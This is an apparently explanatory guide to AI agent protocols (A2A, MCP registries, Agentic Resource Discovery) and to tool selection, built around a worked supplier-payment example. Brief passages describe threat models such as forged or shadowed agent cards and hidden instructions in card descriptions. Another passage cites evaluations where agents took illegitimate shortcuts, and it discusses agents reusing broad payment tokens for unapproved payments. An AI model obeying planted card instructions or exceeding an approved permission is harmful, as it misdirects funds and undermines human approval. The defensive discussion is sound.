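The accounts agent reads the **skills** entries to learn what kinds of work the bank's agent accepts. Unlike an MCP tool definition, a skill has no list of arguments. The A2A Project's *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* calls skills "largely a descriptive concept" and defines them as behaviours that the agent is likely to succeed at. The bank writes these descriptions itself, and Ghumare compares the examples in them to product copy.

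Each interface entry gives an address, a message format and a protocol version. An agent can list several interfaces in order of preference, and the client uses the first one it supports. The client must send its protocol version with every request. If it doesn't, the agent must assume version 0.3, and an agent that supports only 1.0 will return an error.

**Authentication.** This card requires a bearer token, a credential that gives access to whoever holds it. A2A doesn't define how the client gets one, so the company has to arrange that separately, perhaps when it signs up for the bank's service. The bank must check the token on every request. Some agents also offer an extended card that only authenticated clients can fetch, which may list more skills.

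Anyone can write a card that claims to represent a bank. Version 1.0 defines how publishers can sign their cards and how clients can check the signatures, but a valid signature does not show that the publisher is a good choice for the job.

### The payment, step by step

The accounts agent starts by sending a message, which is one turn of communication between the two sides. A message has one or more parts, each holding text, a file, a link or structured data. One part of this message contains the request for the bank to pay the supplier by 30 October, another the invoice as a PDF, and a third the supplier's account details. The message has the role "user" even though an agent sent it, because A2A uses that role for whichever side makes the request.

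According to the A2A Project's *Life of a Task*, the other agent can either return a single message, which ends the exchange, or open a task. A task is a unit of work with its own ID, a current state and, eventually, results. A question about the bank's fees might need only a message. For the payment, the bank's agent opens a task and returns the task's ID.

The client may not receive that ID right away. The A2A Project contradicts itself. Its description of the "SendMessage" operation requires an immediate response, but its description of the settings makes the client wait by default until the task ends or needs something from the client. Ghumare describes waiting as the default and suspects that it causes many timeouts. For a payment that may take hours, the developer should set "returnImmediately" to true.

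The task then moves through some of these states, whose full names begin with "TASK_STATE_":

| State | Meaning | Sensible response from the accounts agent |
|---|---|---|
| SUBMITTED | The bank's agent has acknowledged the task | Wait |
| WORKING | The work is in progress | Wait |
| INPUT_REQUIRED | The bank's agent needs more information | Answer, using the same task ID |
| AUTH_REQUIRED | The bank's agent needs a credential or an approval | Refer the request to someone with the authority |
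| COMPLETED | The task finished successfully | Read the result and check it |
| FAILED | The task ended with an error | Check whether money moved before trying again |
| CANCELED | The task stopped before it was complete | Check whether money moved |
| REJECTED | The bank's agent declined the task | Read the reason, if any, and tell a person |
| UNSPECIFIED | The state is unknown | Ask for the status again |

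The client can follow these changes by checking the task's status at intervals, by keeping a connection open, or by giving the bank a web address for notifications. Notifications suit the payment best because the accounts agent's program doesn't have to stay connected for hours. But the same notification may arrive twice, so the program must not record the payment in the ledger a second time.

The task soon moves to INPUT_REQUIRED, with a status message in which the bank asks whether to convert the euros at today's rate or at the rate on the day of the payment. The accounts agent looks for the answer in the company's payment rules or asks a clerk, then sends it in a new message with the same task ID. The task returns to WORKING, then moves to AUTH_REQUIRED because the bank wants a finance officer to approve the new payee. She approves it in the bank's own app, and the work continues.

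When the task reaches COMPLETED, the accounts agent reads the artifact, which is A2A's term for an output of a task. This artifact contains a payment reference, the amount in euros and the payment date. The A2A Project tells developers to return results as artifacts rather than messages, because a client that loses its connection can miss some messages and the other agent need not store them all. COMPLETED is only the bank agent's own report, so the accounts department should still compare the result with its bank statement.

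An agent can't send more messages to a completed task. If the payment date turns out to be wrong, the accounts agent has to open a new task, which can refer to the old one. It can try to cancel a task that is still running, but the bank may already have sent the money.

A lost connection is as hard to handle here as in an MCP payment call. If the connection drops just after the client sends its first message, the client may not have a task ID to ask about. Every message has an ID that the bank's agent may use to recognise a repeat, but A2A doesn't require this. Version 1.0 added an operation that lists a caller's existing tasks, and the client should use it before resending the payment request.

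### The tools behind the other agent

The bank's agent might use MCP tools to look up exchange rates, search sanctions lists and enter the payment in the bank's systems. The accounts agent never sees these tools. The A2A Project illustrates the same arrangement with a car repair shop. A customer describes a rattling noise to the shop manager's agent over A2A. A mechanic's agent runs a diagnostic scanner through MCP, then asks a supplier's agent for a part over A2A.

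A2A assumes the other agent is opaque. The client gets a card, a task ID, and the states, messages and artifacts that the other side chooses to share, but not the other agent's tools, memory, model or plan. This lets the bank protect its systems and replace them without telling every customer.

When a company hands work to another agent, it knows less about what happened than when it calls a tool itself. An MCP tool also hides its code, but the caller chooses the action and the arguments. If the ledger tool returns the wrong order, the accounts department can repeat the call with the same order number and compare the results. But if the bank's agent pays the wrong supplier, the department can see only its own request and the final artifact. It can't see whether the agent misread the invoice, chose the wrong tool or received bad data from a tool that worked properly.

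Companies already accept similar opacity from their banks. A customer who signs a payment order doesn't see the bank's internal steps, and relies on a contract, a complaints procedure and banking law if something goes wrong. Opacity is a bigger problem when an agent has just found its counterpart and nobody has agreed who pays for mistakes. A2A can carry the request in both cases, but it doesn't provide a contract that settles who is liable.

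### Permission along a chain

The bank's agent can delegate too, and requests for permission then pass back up the chain. Suppose it gives the currency conversion to a dealer's agent, which needs the customer to approve the exchange rate. The dealer's agent moves its task to the AUTH_REQUIRED state. The bank's agent can't give this approval, so it moves its own task to the same state, and the accounts agent asks the finance officer to approve the rate.

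In the second part of his guide, Ghumare describes two rules that limit the risks. First, the credential should go directly to the agent that needs it, over a separate channel. If the officer's credential passed through the A2A messages, the accounts agent and the bank's agent could both read it on the way to the dealer. Second, AUTH_REQUIRED grants no permission by itself, and an agent may not assume that a credential received during one interruption covers later messages about the same task.

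According to AGNTCY's *Agent Identity and Task-Based Access Control* (2026), the A2A specification explicitly declines to define what a permission covers or how long it lasts. As a result, someone who means to authorize one task may give the agent broader authority. Suppose the officer's approval creates a token that lets the bank's agent make any payment from the company's account for a day. The agent could pay the Swiss supplier correctly and then use the same token for a payment that nobody approved. A token limited to one payee, one amount and one day would prevent this, but the bank and the company have to build that limit themselves.

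AGNTCY is an open-source project that Cisco started, and its article promotes its own identity system as the remedy, but its concern is reasonable. The article cites controlled evaluations, including some by Anthropic, in which agents with a legitimate goal found illegitimate ways to reach it, though none of this happened in a production system. Narrow permissions limit the damage from an attack, a mistake or an agent's own shortcut.

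An agent can also lose track of who originally requested a task. The dealer's agent can authenticate the bank's agent without learning which customer wanted the conversion or what that customer approved. An individual draft submitted to the IETF, the organisation that develops internet standards, proposes tokens that would preserve the original requester's identity and authorization through the whole chain of agents and make the chain auditable. Anyone can submit such a draft, and it is not a standard. DSR Corporation's *OID4VC in Agent2Agent protocol* (2026) likewise argues that agents have no standard way to prove on whose authority they act, but proposes its own solution. Surapaneni and colleagues had listed agent identity and delegated authority as future work when Google donated A2A in June 2025.

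Ghumare summarises two security analyses of how an agent could delegate work to the wrong party. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, ranked forged cards and weak proof of a server's identity among the main threats. Palo Alto Networks, a security company, described "shadowing", in which an attacker copies a trusted agent's card and changes only the address. It also described a counterpart of tool poisoning, in which a card's descriptions or examples contain hidden instructions. Both analyses are threat models and do not measure how often such attacks occur.

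Chains of agents make both attacks harder to notice. If the bank's agent picked a dealer from a shadowed card, the payment details would go to a stranger, and the accounts agent would see only that the task was still WORKING. The company could verify the bank's card and still not know that the dealer existed.

Finding the cause of a bad payment can therefore require records from all three organisations. Ghumare reports that builders complain about this, because each layer keeps its own logs. The accounts department should at least store the task ID, the context ID (which groups related tasks), every message and artifact, and the name of the person who gave each approval. Before delegating payments, it should also ask the bank whether the bank's agent may pass work on, to whom, and whether the bank remains responsible if the agent does so.

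### Could the bank's agent be an MCP tool?

A developer could avoid A2A by wrapping the bank's agent as an MCP tool, perhaps called "ask_bank", that takes a single text argument. The company would then have one protocol to run and one list of tools to manage. MCP's support for questions and long calls makes this easier than it was in 2025. The A2A Project accepts that an agent could offer some of its skills through MCP if they are well defined and don't depend on earlier exchanges.

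Google's *How A2A is building a world of collaborative agents* argues that treating an agent like an ordinary programming interface "severely limits its potential", because agents are "fluid and autonomous". This is the protocol inventor's view of good design, not a measured result. An agent wrapped in such an interface can still plan and hold a conversation, since almost any request can be sent as text.

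The better argument for A2A is that each bank's wrapper would work differently. One might report a refused payment as an error and another as a normal result containing an apology. Each would need its own way to show that a payment is waiting for approval, list open jobs and connect a correction to the original request. A marketplace that works with two hundred banks would have to handle all these variations, a problem similar to the separate connectors that MCP was meant to replace. With A2A, it can use the same task states and operations for every bank. A2A only standardises how agents send questions and artifacts, so their contents would still differ between banks.

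The choice of protocol doesn't have to affect the rest of the caller's program. Microsoft (2026) describes a software framework that lets a developer replace a local agent with a remote A2A agent without changing the code that calls it. A company could therefore start with a wrapper and move to A2A when it has more counterparties, provided it keeps the connection separate from its payment rules.

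Wrapping an agent as a tool doesn't make it any more transparent, and can hide that it is an agent at all. An MCP server may offer a tool called "schedule_payment" that passes the request to a language model, which then decides what to do. The accounts agent and anyone reviewing the call would see an ordinary tool with a fixed schema. Whoever sets up the connection should ask the provider whether an agent does the work and, if so, apply the same permission limits as for a delegation over A2A.

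For a company with one bank and routine domestic payments, an MCP tool with fixed arguments is the better choice, because it leaves the fewest decisions to the other side. A2A is worth its extra complexity when many independent organisations take on work whose steps the caller can't foresee.

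## Finding tools that are not yet connected

The accounts agent reached the ledger server and the bank's agent at addresses the company already had. But it has no address for a server that can check the Swiss supplier's tax number, and neither MCP nor A2A can supply one. Jones (2026) points out in *The Missing Layer in AI Interoperability*, an article for the Agentic AI Foundation, that a client currently has to look for each kind of tool in separate places and learn the rules of all of them.

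If the agent knows the tax authority's web domain, it still has to learn whether an MCP server runs there and at which address. A2A handles this case with an Agent Card at a fixed path on the domain, but MCP has no settled equivalent. If the agent knows only that it needs to check a Swiss tax number, it also needs some kind of index to find out who offers such a check.

### Four ways to find a checker

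| Way of finding | Who does the work | What it misses | How failure shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person types in an address | A developer or administrator looks for the server and sets up the connection | Every tool that this person has not heard of | The agent stops at a task it has no tool for, and a mistyped address usually produces an error |
| A directory inside the AI application | The vendor chooses and lists tools, and the user switches them on | Tools the vendor has not listed, such as those for a small country or a company's internal systems | The user finds nothing and cannot tell whether a tool exists elsewhere |
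| A public registry | Publishers submit entries, and a person or program searches them | Servers whose publishers never submitted an entry | The search returns nothing, or many similar entries that somebody has to compare |
| Search by the agent at run time | Publishers post files, search services index them, and the agent writes the query | Publishers with no file, or with a file the service has not read | The agent receives a plausible list without the right tool and continues |

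A person setting up the connection is likely to notice at once if a search fails. She may know that the Swiss authorities publish a business register, and if a directory doesn't list it, she will look elsewhere. An agent searching during a payment run lacks that knowledge unless its model happens to supply it. A search service that ranks entries by similarity can also nearly always return something, so the agent may never get an empty list, which would be its signal to stop.

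Claude and ChatGPT both have directories of the second kind. Microsoft compares curated directories to the early web's hand-made lists of websites, which could not keep up with the number of pages. The comparison is fair for someone who wants access to everything, but a short, well-maintained list is enough for an accounts department that pays suppliers in only five countries.

A company can also combine these methods. An administrator might fill a private registry with forty tools and let the agent search it at run time. The agent then finds tools by itself, but only among those the administrator has added.

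### The MCP Registry

The official MCP Registry is a public index of MCP servers, which the protocol's maintainers opened as a preview in September 2025. It holds descriptions of servers but not their code. Each entry is a JSON document in a format called "server.json" that gives the server's name, description, version number and location. The location is a web address for a remote server, or the name of a package in a library such as NPM or PyPI for a local one.

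Names in the registry begin with the publisher's domain with its parts in reverse order, so the owner of taxcheck.example could publish a server as "example.taxcheck/number-check". To show that it controls the domain, the company places a public key in the domain's DNS records or in a file on its website, and signs its login to the registry with the matching private key. A developer without a domain can log in through GitHub and publish under a name that starts with "io.github" and their username. If the entry points to a package, the package must also contain the entry's name, which stops publishers from claiming somebody else's package.

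These checks connect a name to a domain or a GitHub account. They would stop a stranger from publishing under "example.taxcheck", but not from registering a similar domain and publishing a worse checker under that name. The registry does not test whether a server works as described. It leaves security scanning to the package libraries and to other registries. Those other registries can also copy its entries and add ratings, reviews or a better search.

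The official registry also lists only MCP servers whose publishers submitted them. According to Jones, a server might be in the official registry or a third-party directory, or might exist only as a repository on GitHub. Agents and skills (packaged instructions that teach an agent how to do a task) are listed elsewhere. An accounts agent that searched only the official registry could therefore miss a good tax checker, and would miss any tax service available only as an A2A agent.

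### Server cards

An MCP server card is a proposed document that would describe a server to clients before they connect, roughly as the Agent Card does for an A2A agent. Model Context Protocol's *Server Card Charter* set up a working group in March 2026, led by engineers from Anthropic and GitHub, to define the card's format and how clients find it. Under the charter, the group should keep the format as close as possible to a subset of "server.json", so publishers should not have to write two quite different descriptions of the same server.

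As of 25 May 2026, the charter still listed the proposal, SEP-2127, as a draft, about seven weeks after its target date of 3 April. The charter also left open where the card should be, naming a fixed address on the server's domain as one option. The draft specification of AI Catalog, a format for listing tools and agents, has an example with the card at "/.well-known/mcp/server-card.json". *The "mcp" URI Scheme and MCP Server Discovery Mechanism* (Serra, 2026) proposes a different file at "/.well-known/mcp-server", which can contain a link to the card. A client that tries only one of these paths will miss a server whose file is at the other.

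Serra's proposal is an individual draft at the IETF and was due to expire on 25 September 2026 unless renewed. It would introduce a new kind of address, such as "mcp://example.com", which a client turns into the server's real address by fetching the file at the fixed path. If the client finds nothing there, it may try "/mcp" on the same domain as a last resort. Domain owners can also add a DNS record, which lets a crawler (a program that visits many sites automatically) check for a server with one small query instead of opening a secure web connection. These methods all require a known domain, and Serra explicitly leaves crawling and indexing to others. The scheme would therefore help an agent that already has the tax authority's domain, but not one that has only a description of its task.

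A fixed path is also useful only if publishers put something there. A2A defines a path for its Agent Cards, but *Agentic Resource Discovery* reports only 65 cards across 22,341 hosts, or about 0.3%. The report comes from API Evangelist, a research site about APIs, the interfaces that programs use to call each other. Most of those hosts probably have no agent to advertise, so the figure shows how rarely a client would find a card by trying domains and doesn't measure how many publishers have an agent but no card.

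### A catalogue on the publisher's own domain

AI Catalog is broader than the server card. A publisher lists everything it offers to agents in one JSON file, including MCP servers, A2A agents, skills and datasets. Each entry needs an identifier, a readable name, a media type, and either a link to the full description or the description itself. The media type, a standard label for a file's format such as "application/pdf", lets a client that supports only MCP pick out the MCP entries without opening the others. The AI Catalog working group, under the Linux Foundation, includes people from both MCP and A2A.

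Jones stresses that the catalogue only points to existing documents, such as Agent Cards, and doesn't change their format. A universal format would have required every community to agree on how to describe its tools, which she considers slow and usually unrealistic. Each entry contains a card's full address, so a client that has found the catalogue doesn't have to guess the server card's path.

Large organisations can divide their catalogues using bundles and collections. A bundle is an entry that contains a second catalogue of things meant to be used together, such as a finance agent and the market data it needs. A collection is a link to a separate catalogue for a department or product line. Two catalogues could link to each other and send a client into an endless loop, so the draft requires clients to limit how many levels they follow and recommends a limit of eight.

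An agent with no existing connection to the publisher still needs a way to find the catalogue. AGNTCY (2026) describes the catalogue as a static index that other protocols can serve, and names Agentic Resource Discovery (ARD) as one of them. ARD specifies how search services collect catalogues and answer queries about them. According to API Evangelist, Junjie Bu of Google, R.V. Guha of Microsoft and Shaun Smith of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, published version 0.9 on 28 May 2026. Guha had earlier worked on Schema.org, a shared vocabulary that websites use to describe their content to search engines.

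Search Engine Journal's *Google, Microsoft Back Draft AI Agent Discovery Spec* reports that eleven companies publicly announced ARD on 17 June: Cisco, Databricks, GitHub, GoDaddy, Google, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Nvidia, Salesforce, ServiceNow and Snowflake. ARD's three authors control changes to the text, though. API Evangelist found no charter, working group or foundation behind ARD itself, whereas MCP and A2A both have a foundation. The latest version, 0.91, dates from 26 August and is still marked "Proposal".

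### From the file to the first call

Suppose a firm called TaxCheck runs an MCP server that checks Swiss tax numbers. Under ARD, it would describe the server in a file on its own domain:

```json
{
  "specVersion": "1.0",
  "host": { "displayName": "TaxCheck" },
  "entries": [
    {
      "identifier": "urn:air:taxcheck.example:tax:number-check",
      "displayName": "Swiss tax number checker",
      "type": "application/mcp-server-card+json",
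      "url": "https://taxcheck.example/mcp/server-card.json",
      "description": "Checks whether a Swiss tax number is registered and active.",
      "representativeQueries": [
        "Is this Swiss supplier's tax number valid?",
        "Check a Swiss tax number before paying an invoice"
      ]
    }
  ]
}
```

The identifier contains the publisher's domain, so no central body has to assign names. The "type" is the media type, and the "url" points to the server's own description. The "representativeQueries" are examples of user requests the tool could help with, and the specification recommends two to five. In *I added Agentic Resource Discovery to 0xinsider so agents*, Lasn says that writing them for his own site was much like choosing search keywords.

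A search service, which ARD calls a registry, then collects the file by sending a crawler to check the fixed path on each domain it visits. A publisher can also direct crawlers to the file with a line in robots.txt (a file of instructions for crawlers), a link in a web page's code, or a DNS record. Agent Finder (2026), an earlier draft dated 5 May 2026, requires every registry to support this kind of crawling and also allows registries to scan code repositories and package libraries.

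Before adding an entry to its index, the registry must check that the publisher may use the entry's identifier. Under Agent Finder's instructions for builders, the registry compares the domain in the identifier with the domain that served the file. If untrusted.com lists a tax agent under google.com, the registry must reject the entry unless it has cryptographic proof of its identity, which the publisher can supply in an optional "trust manifest".

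This rule suits a company with its own domain better than a developer who publishes on somebody else's. In an example from the Agent Finder draft, a developer called Alice keeps her catalogue on GitHub's web hosting service. The catalogue lists a weather tool with an identifier under Hugging Face's domain and includes no cryptographic proof. A registry that applied the rule strictly would have to reject this example.

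The registry next prepares the entry for search. It converts each sample query into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, so that sentences with similar meanings get similar vectors. When the accounts agent sends the question "Which tool can check a Swiss supplier's tax number?", the registry converts that as well and compares the two. The measure in Agent Finder's instructions is cosine similarity. For a question with vector q and a sample query with vector r, it is

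(q · r) / (|q| |r|),

where q · r is the sum of the products of matching numbers, and |q| and |r| are the lengths of the vectors. Real vectors have hundreds of numbers, but two are enough to show the calculation. For q = (3, 4) and r = (4, 3), the similarity is (12 + 12) / (5 × 5), or 0.96, which is close to the maximum of 1. For q = (3, 4) and r = (4, −3), it is 0, which means that the two sentences are unrelated by this measure. The method can match "foreign exchange" to "forex" although the words differ.

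The agent's request can also include filters, for example to return only MCP servers. Whoever runs the registry can learn something about the job from the request, so the accounts agent should describe the kind of check it needs and leave out the supplier's name and number.

The registry returns a ranked list of entries, each with a relevance score from 0 to 100. According to Agent Finder, software must not treat the score as a rating of trust, compliance or safety. A score of 95 for TaxCheck would mean that its published text closely matches the question, but a careless or dishonest publisher could write the same text.

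Scores from different registries may not be comparable. A client can ask a registry to search only its own index, to add links to other registries, or to query the other registries itself and merge the results. Agent Finder's sample answer lists a score of 95 from one registry alongside 88 from another. Each registry calculates its own scores and the draft defines no common scale, so the entry with 88 could be the better match.

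ARD's role ends when the agent selects TaxCheck. The client then fetches the server card, connects through MCP, lists the tools and goes through OAuth if the server requires it. Finding the server doesn't give the company an account there, so if TaxCheck charges for each lookup, somebody at the company may still have to sign a contract before the agent can use it. InfoQ's *Google and Industry Partners Announce Agentic Resource Discovery Specification for AI Agents* reports that people online pointed out that ARD's usefulness will depend on the quality of the tools and on how their owners handle access and prices.

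Bu, Guha and Smith (2026) argue in *ARD Specification* that moving the search out of the model saves space in the context window and lets a registry use information the model would not have, such as how often people use a tool. Their argument does not settle whether agents also end up with better tools, which is an empirical question.

### The first implementations

GitHub released agent finder on the day of the announcement. It lets Copilot search for MCP servers, skills and agents during a task and load the ones it needs. AI Central's *The Agentic Yellow Pages* reports that it is available on all Copilot plans. Copilot searches either GitHub's catalogue of public tools or a company's private registry. Microsoft presents ARD as an alternative to curated directories, yet it describes GitHub's public catalogue as curated. So in practice, agent finder is closer to an agent searching a directory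 inside an application than to one searching the open web.

Hugging Face released its Discover Tool at the same time. The tool searches skills, machine-learning applications and MCP servers on Hugging Face's site, and can query other Agentic Resource Discovery (ARD) services. Cisco connected ARD to the directory of its AGNTCY project. In *Announcing the Agentic Resource Discovery specification*, Google promised to support ARD in its Agent Registry, a product for companies, "in the coming months".

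Two publishers have described their attempts to be found by agents. *Helping agents discover my site search with Agentic Resource Discovery* describes how Buytaert, who created Drupal, a widely used system for managing websites, listed his blog's search function in a file. Creating the file took him less than an hour because he already had a formal description of the search function. He then queried Hugging Face's registry, which followed the protocol correctly but returned only skills that Hugging Face itself hosted.

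Lasn runs 0xinsider, a site that analyses bets on the prediction market Polymarket, and published nine entries. His firewall challenged visitors that did not look like web browsers, so it blocked the registries' crawlers, even though the file opened normally in his browser. He fixed that with one line of configuration. On 23 September 2026 he searched a registry run by ora.ai using a description of what his site does, and the site was not among the results. When he searched for it by name, he got entries that ora.ai had written instead of the nine he had published.

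Two sites are too few to measure how well ARD search works, and both publishers tested it within months of the announcement. Their experience does show that when a search misses a tool, the publisher sees a valid file and no error message, while the agent gets a list of other tools with nothing to indicate that a better match exists.

### How many sites publish a catalogue

API Evangelist's *ARD* (2026) has the only independent count. By 31 July 2026, about six weeks after the announcement, API Evangelist had checked 43,834 domains for the file, of which 37,751 were reachable. Nine publishers had one, about one per 4,200 reachable domains. Four of the nine passed ARD's official test, and none met every requirement of both ARD and AI Catalog. A separate check of 127 domains belonging to the eleven companies behind ARD found files from only two companies, Hugging Face and Cisco, and Cisco's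 failed the test.

The domains came from API Evangelist's list of companies that offer APIs. These companies have more reason than most to publish a catalogue, so the share across the whole web is probably even lower. The total number of publishers is certainly higher than nine, because the list does not cover every site. For example, the nine do not include Buytaert's blog, which has a catalogue, or specification.website, which publishes a signed catalogue and the guide *Agentic Resource Discovery (ARD)* (2026). API Evangelist sells a longer report on the subject. Its summary places seven of the nine publishers outside the eleven companies, but eight of the nine it names are outside, all except Hugging Face. Neither the sale of the report nor this discrepancy changes the conclusion that very few sites had adopted ARD by the end of July.

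There were also few registries to search. API Evangelist found four, and any referral from one of them led to another index run by the same operator. The public registry in the specification's examples did not exist at its stated address. Buytaert noted in July that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic belonged to the group behind ARD. Publishers have little reason to maintain a catalogue if few agents search for it, and developers have little reason to add search to their agents while few catalogues exist.

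Frequent changes to the draft have made things harder for those who did publish. Two of the five failures in the official test came from publishers whose identifiers began with "urn:ai", the prefix ARD specified before it was changed to "urn:air". The change came without a numbered release that would have alerted publishers. According to *ard-publish*, the page for a tool that generates these files, three spellings of the media type for MCP servers are in use. Some registries silently drop entries that use the wrong one.

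Version 0.91 then renamed the file itself from "ai-catalog.json" to "ard.json". Search Engine Journal's *Google Lighthouse Adds Audit For AI Agent Resource Discovery* reports that registries must now look for the new name and may ignore the old one. But the ARD test added in September to Lighthouse, Google's tool for checking websites, looks only for the old name unless the site points to the file in another way. A site that follows the current specification may therefore get "Not Applicable". For now, a publisher should put the file at both paths and fetch both from an outside server to check that no firewall blocks them.

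With adoption at this level, an accounts agent that searches public ARD registries for a Swiss tax checker is unlikely to find the best one, and may not find one at all. A person will do better by going to the Swiss tax authority's website and entering the address of the service the authority recommends, which they have to do only once. Run-time search is more useful today inside a large company, where one department can list its servers in a private registry for another department's agents to find, without anyone publishing a file on the open web.

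## Choosing one tool from many

Suppose the company has connected its accounts agent to the ledger, a tax checker, the email system and a dozen other servers. The agent now has several hundred tools, and the model has to pick one for each step of the invoice job. Even if every publisher is honest, more tools can make the agent worse, because their descriptions fill the context window, similar tools are easy to confuse, and many descriptions leave out something the model needs.

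### What the descriptions cost

The number of tools is a poor guide to how many tokens they take up. Anthropic's *Introducing advanced tool use on the Claude Developer Platform* gives the example of five servers whose 58 tools take up about 55,000 tokens before the user has asked for anything, or almost 950 per tool. Agyemang, Agyare and colleagues (2026), in *Cartograph*, counted 38,250 tokens for 374 tools on 22 servers, or about 102 per tool. *Scalable LLM Agent Tool Access in the Cloud* (2026) reports more than 166,000 tokens for 120 networking tools with the model Qwen3-MAX, or nearly 1,400 per tool.

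The host also sends the definitions again each time it calls the model. In *ComplexMCP*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) calculated what this costs in a test with over 300 tools, whose definitions took about 30,000 tokens. An average job needed 11 tool calls and so 12 calls to the model, or roughly 360,000 tokens of definitions. Providers charge less for text they have already processed. If repeated text costs a tenth of the normal price, the 12 copies cost as much as 2.1 copies at full price (1 + 11 × 0.1), or about 63,000 tokens. The model's output averaged 901 tokens per job. Even if output costs six times as much as input, that is equivalent to about 5,400 input tokens, so the definitions cost more than ten times as much as the output.

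Long lists also take time to process. In the cloud study, Qwen3-MAX needed more than 100 seconds to choose a tool and fill in its arguments when it had 120 tools, and more than 200 seconds when it had 180.

### Similar tools and incomplete descriptions

According to Anthropic, the most common failures are choosing the wrong tool and filling in the wrong arguments, especially when tools have similar names, such as "notification-send-user" and "notification-send-channel". Such pairs seem to come mostly from the same publisher. For *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains*, Afsar (2026) drew 400 servers at random from the registry's local servers on NPM and tried to start each one. The 195 that ran offered 2,766 tools. Measured by shared words, 2.8% of the tools had a near-duplicate, always on the same server. A ledger server, for example, might have separate tools to list, get and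 create invoices. But comparing words does not detect tools that do the same job in different words, so it would probably miss two tax checkers from competing firms.

Nearly all of these tools had a description, but 58.8% had no annotations showing whether the tool only read data or could change it. A description may also be too vague to help. Anthropic contrasts "Execute order query" with a description that lists the fields a user can search and the data the tool returns. *From Docs to Descriptions* (2026) collected 10,831 MCP servers to classify such defects. Its criteria include accuracy, meaning the description must match what the code does.

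Even a complete schema can leave conventions unclear. For example, a payment tool may accept a due date as text without specifying whether to write "2026-10-30" or "30 October". Developers can clarify this by adding sample calls to the tool's definition. In Anthropic's internal tests, adding samples raised accuracy on complex arguments from 72% to 90%. The samples take up space in the context window, so they are most useful for tools whose arguments are easy to get wrong.

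### Do current models still lose accuracy?

Anthropic warns in its current documentation, *Tool search tool*, that Claude gets worse at picking the right tool once it has more than 30 to 50, but gives no data. A 2025 study by Kate and colleagues supports the warning. Performance fell by 7% to 85% in tests with 49 to 741 tools, according to *Scaling Enterprise Agent Routing* (2026), which cites the study.

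Newer models differ widely. Xu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *ToolBottleneckBench*, tested 21 configurations, each a model with a particular provider and settings. They gave each one the same office tasks with either 8 or 128 tools in view. On average, the longer list lowered the success rate by 12.3 percentage points. In this main test, the program removed the unnecessary tools as soon as the model had called a correct one. When the full list stayed in view, the average loss was 17.5 points. The table shows six of the configurations:

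| Model | Change in success, list shortened after first correct call (points) | Change in success, full list throughout (points) | Runs with 128 tools cut off by the output limit, main test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.0 | +1.4 | 0% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | +2.8 | −16.7 | 0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | −18.1 | −20.8 | 0.7% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | −52.1 | −50.0 | 67.4% |
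| GLM-5.3 | −53.5 | −59.7 | 56.2% |

Most of the large losses came from the output limit, as the last column shows. The program limited each response to 1,024 tokens, which for many models included their reasoning. With 128 tools, 411 runs hit this limit, 391 of them before the model had called any tool. When the researchers raised the limit to 16,384 tokens for the six configurations it affected most, those configurations' average loss fell from 43.7 points to 2.7. A developer whose agent fails with a long list of tools should therefore check the output limit before blaming the model's judgement. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, however, lost 18 points even though it rarely hit the limit.

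The test made choosing easier than it often is in practice. Each tool's description named a workspace, a region and a collection, and the model had instructions to use only tools whose labels matched the request. An accounts agent usually has no such rule and must judge which of several plausible tools fits. The zero for Claude Opus 5.5 shows that a long list of tools did not impair its choices, but it doesn't show that the model can always tell similar tools apart.

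Li and colleagues saw a similar split among older models. Adding irrelevant tools until there were more than 300 had little effect on Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Opus 4 but clearly lowered the success of GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3. *PlanBench-XL* (2026) reports 77.06% accuracy for Gemini 3.1 Pro and less than 60% for most other models. The benchmark has 1,665 tools, according to *Explore Separately, Adopt Selectively* (2026), but its tasks also require long plans, so these scores don't isolate the effect of having many tools.

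The strongest current models seem to lose little accuracy when given about a hundred clearly labelled tools, but many others lose more. Every model still has to process the tool definitions, and with enough tools these no longer fit in the context window.

### Loading definitions on demand

*From Tool Orchestration to Code Execution* (2026) points out that MCP does not specify how much of a tool's metadata the model must see. A host can fetch every definition with "tools/list" and put only some of them into the prompt.

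| Method | What the model sees at first | When it pays | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Load everything | Every definition | There are few tools, or most jobs use most of them | The cost rises with every new server |
| Search the descriptions | A search tool and a few common tools | There are many tools, but each job needs only a few | The model cannot choose a tool that the search misses |
| Rank servers, then their tools | The same as with search | The catalogue is large and each server has a distinct subject | Ruling out a server rules out all its tools |
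| Let the model write code | A way to run code and open files of definitions | A job needs many calls or produces bulky results | The code needs a secure place to run |

In Anthropic's version of search, the developer still sends every definition to the provider but marks most of them for deferred loading. At first, the model sees only a search tool and the unmarked definitions. To find a tax checker, it can write a text pattern or a query in ordinary words. For the latter, the service uses BM25, a standard formula that ranks texts by the words they share with the query and gives rare words more weight. The service returns up to five tools by default and adds their full definitions to the conversation. The start of the prompt stays the same, so the provider can reuse its earlier processing of it. If nothing matches, the model gets an empty list, a sign that it should try other words or ask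 a person.

Anthropic recommends tool search when there are ten or more tools or their definitions take more than 10,000 tokens, and suggests keeping the three to five most used tools loaded. It says search typically reduces the context space used by definitions by over 85%. In its internal tests with large tool libraries, search raised the accuracy of Claude Opus 4 from 49% to 74%, and of Claude Opus 4.5 from 79.5% to 88.1%. These are a vendor's figures for its own product, and the announcement doesn't describe the tasks. Both models are also several releases old. Opus 4.5 gained less than Opus 4, as one would expect if newer models handle long tool lists better.

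Some agents switch to search automatically. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of the source code of eleven coding agents, reports that Hermes does so when the definitions of its MCP and plugin tools would fill more than 10% of the context window. In a 200,000-token window, the threshold is 20,000 tokens, enough for about 195 tools as short as Cartograph's but only 21 as long as those in Anthropic's example. A threshold in tokens therefore works better than a fixed number of tools.

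A company can also put the search on a gateway that all its AI applications share. *Hybrid Semantic Tool Discovery for Enterprise MCP Gateway* (2026) describes one that offers just two tools, one to search and one to run whatever the search finds. It worked with six existing applications, including ChatGPT and GitHub Copilot, without changes to any of them. But the gateway may repeatedly miss tools with poor descriptions, and it cannot detect this.

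### Cartograph, a search that ranks servers first

Cartograph is a program that sits between an agent and its MCP servers. It shows the agent three tools: one to search the catalogue, one to report the catalogue's status and one to call a tool that the search has found. Agyemang and colleagues ran it on their 22 servers, which they used mostly for security research.

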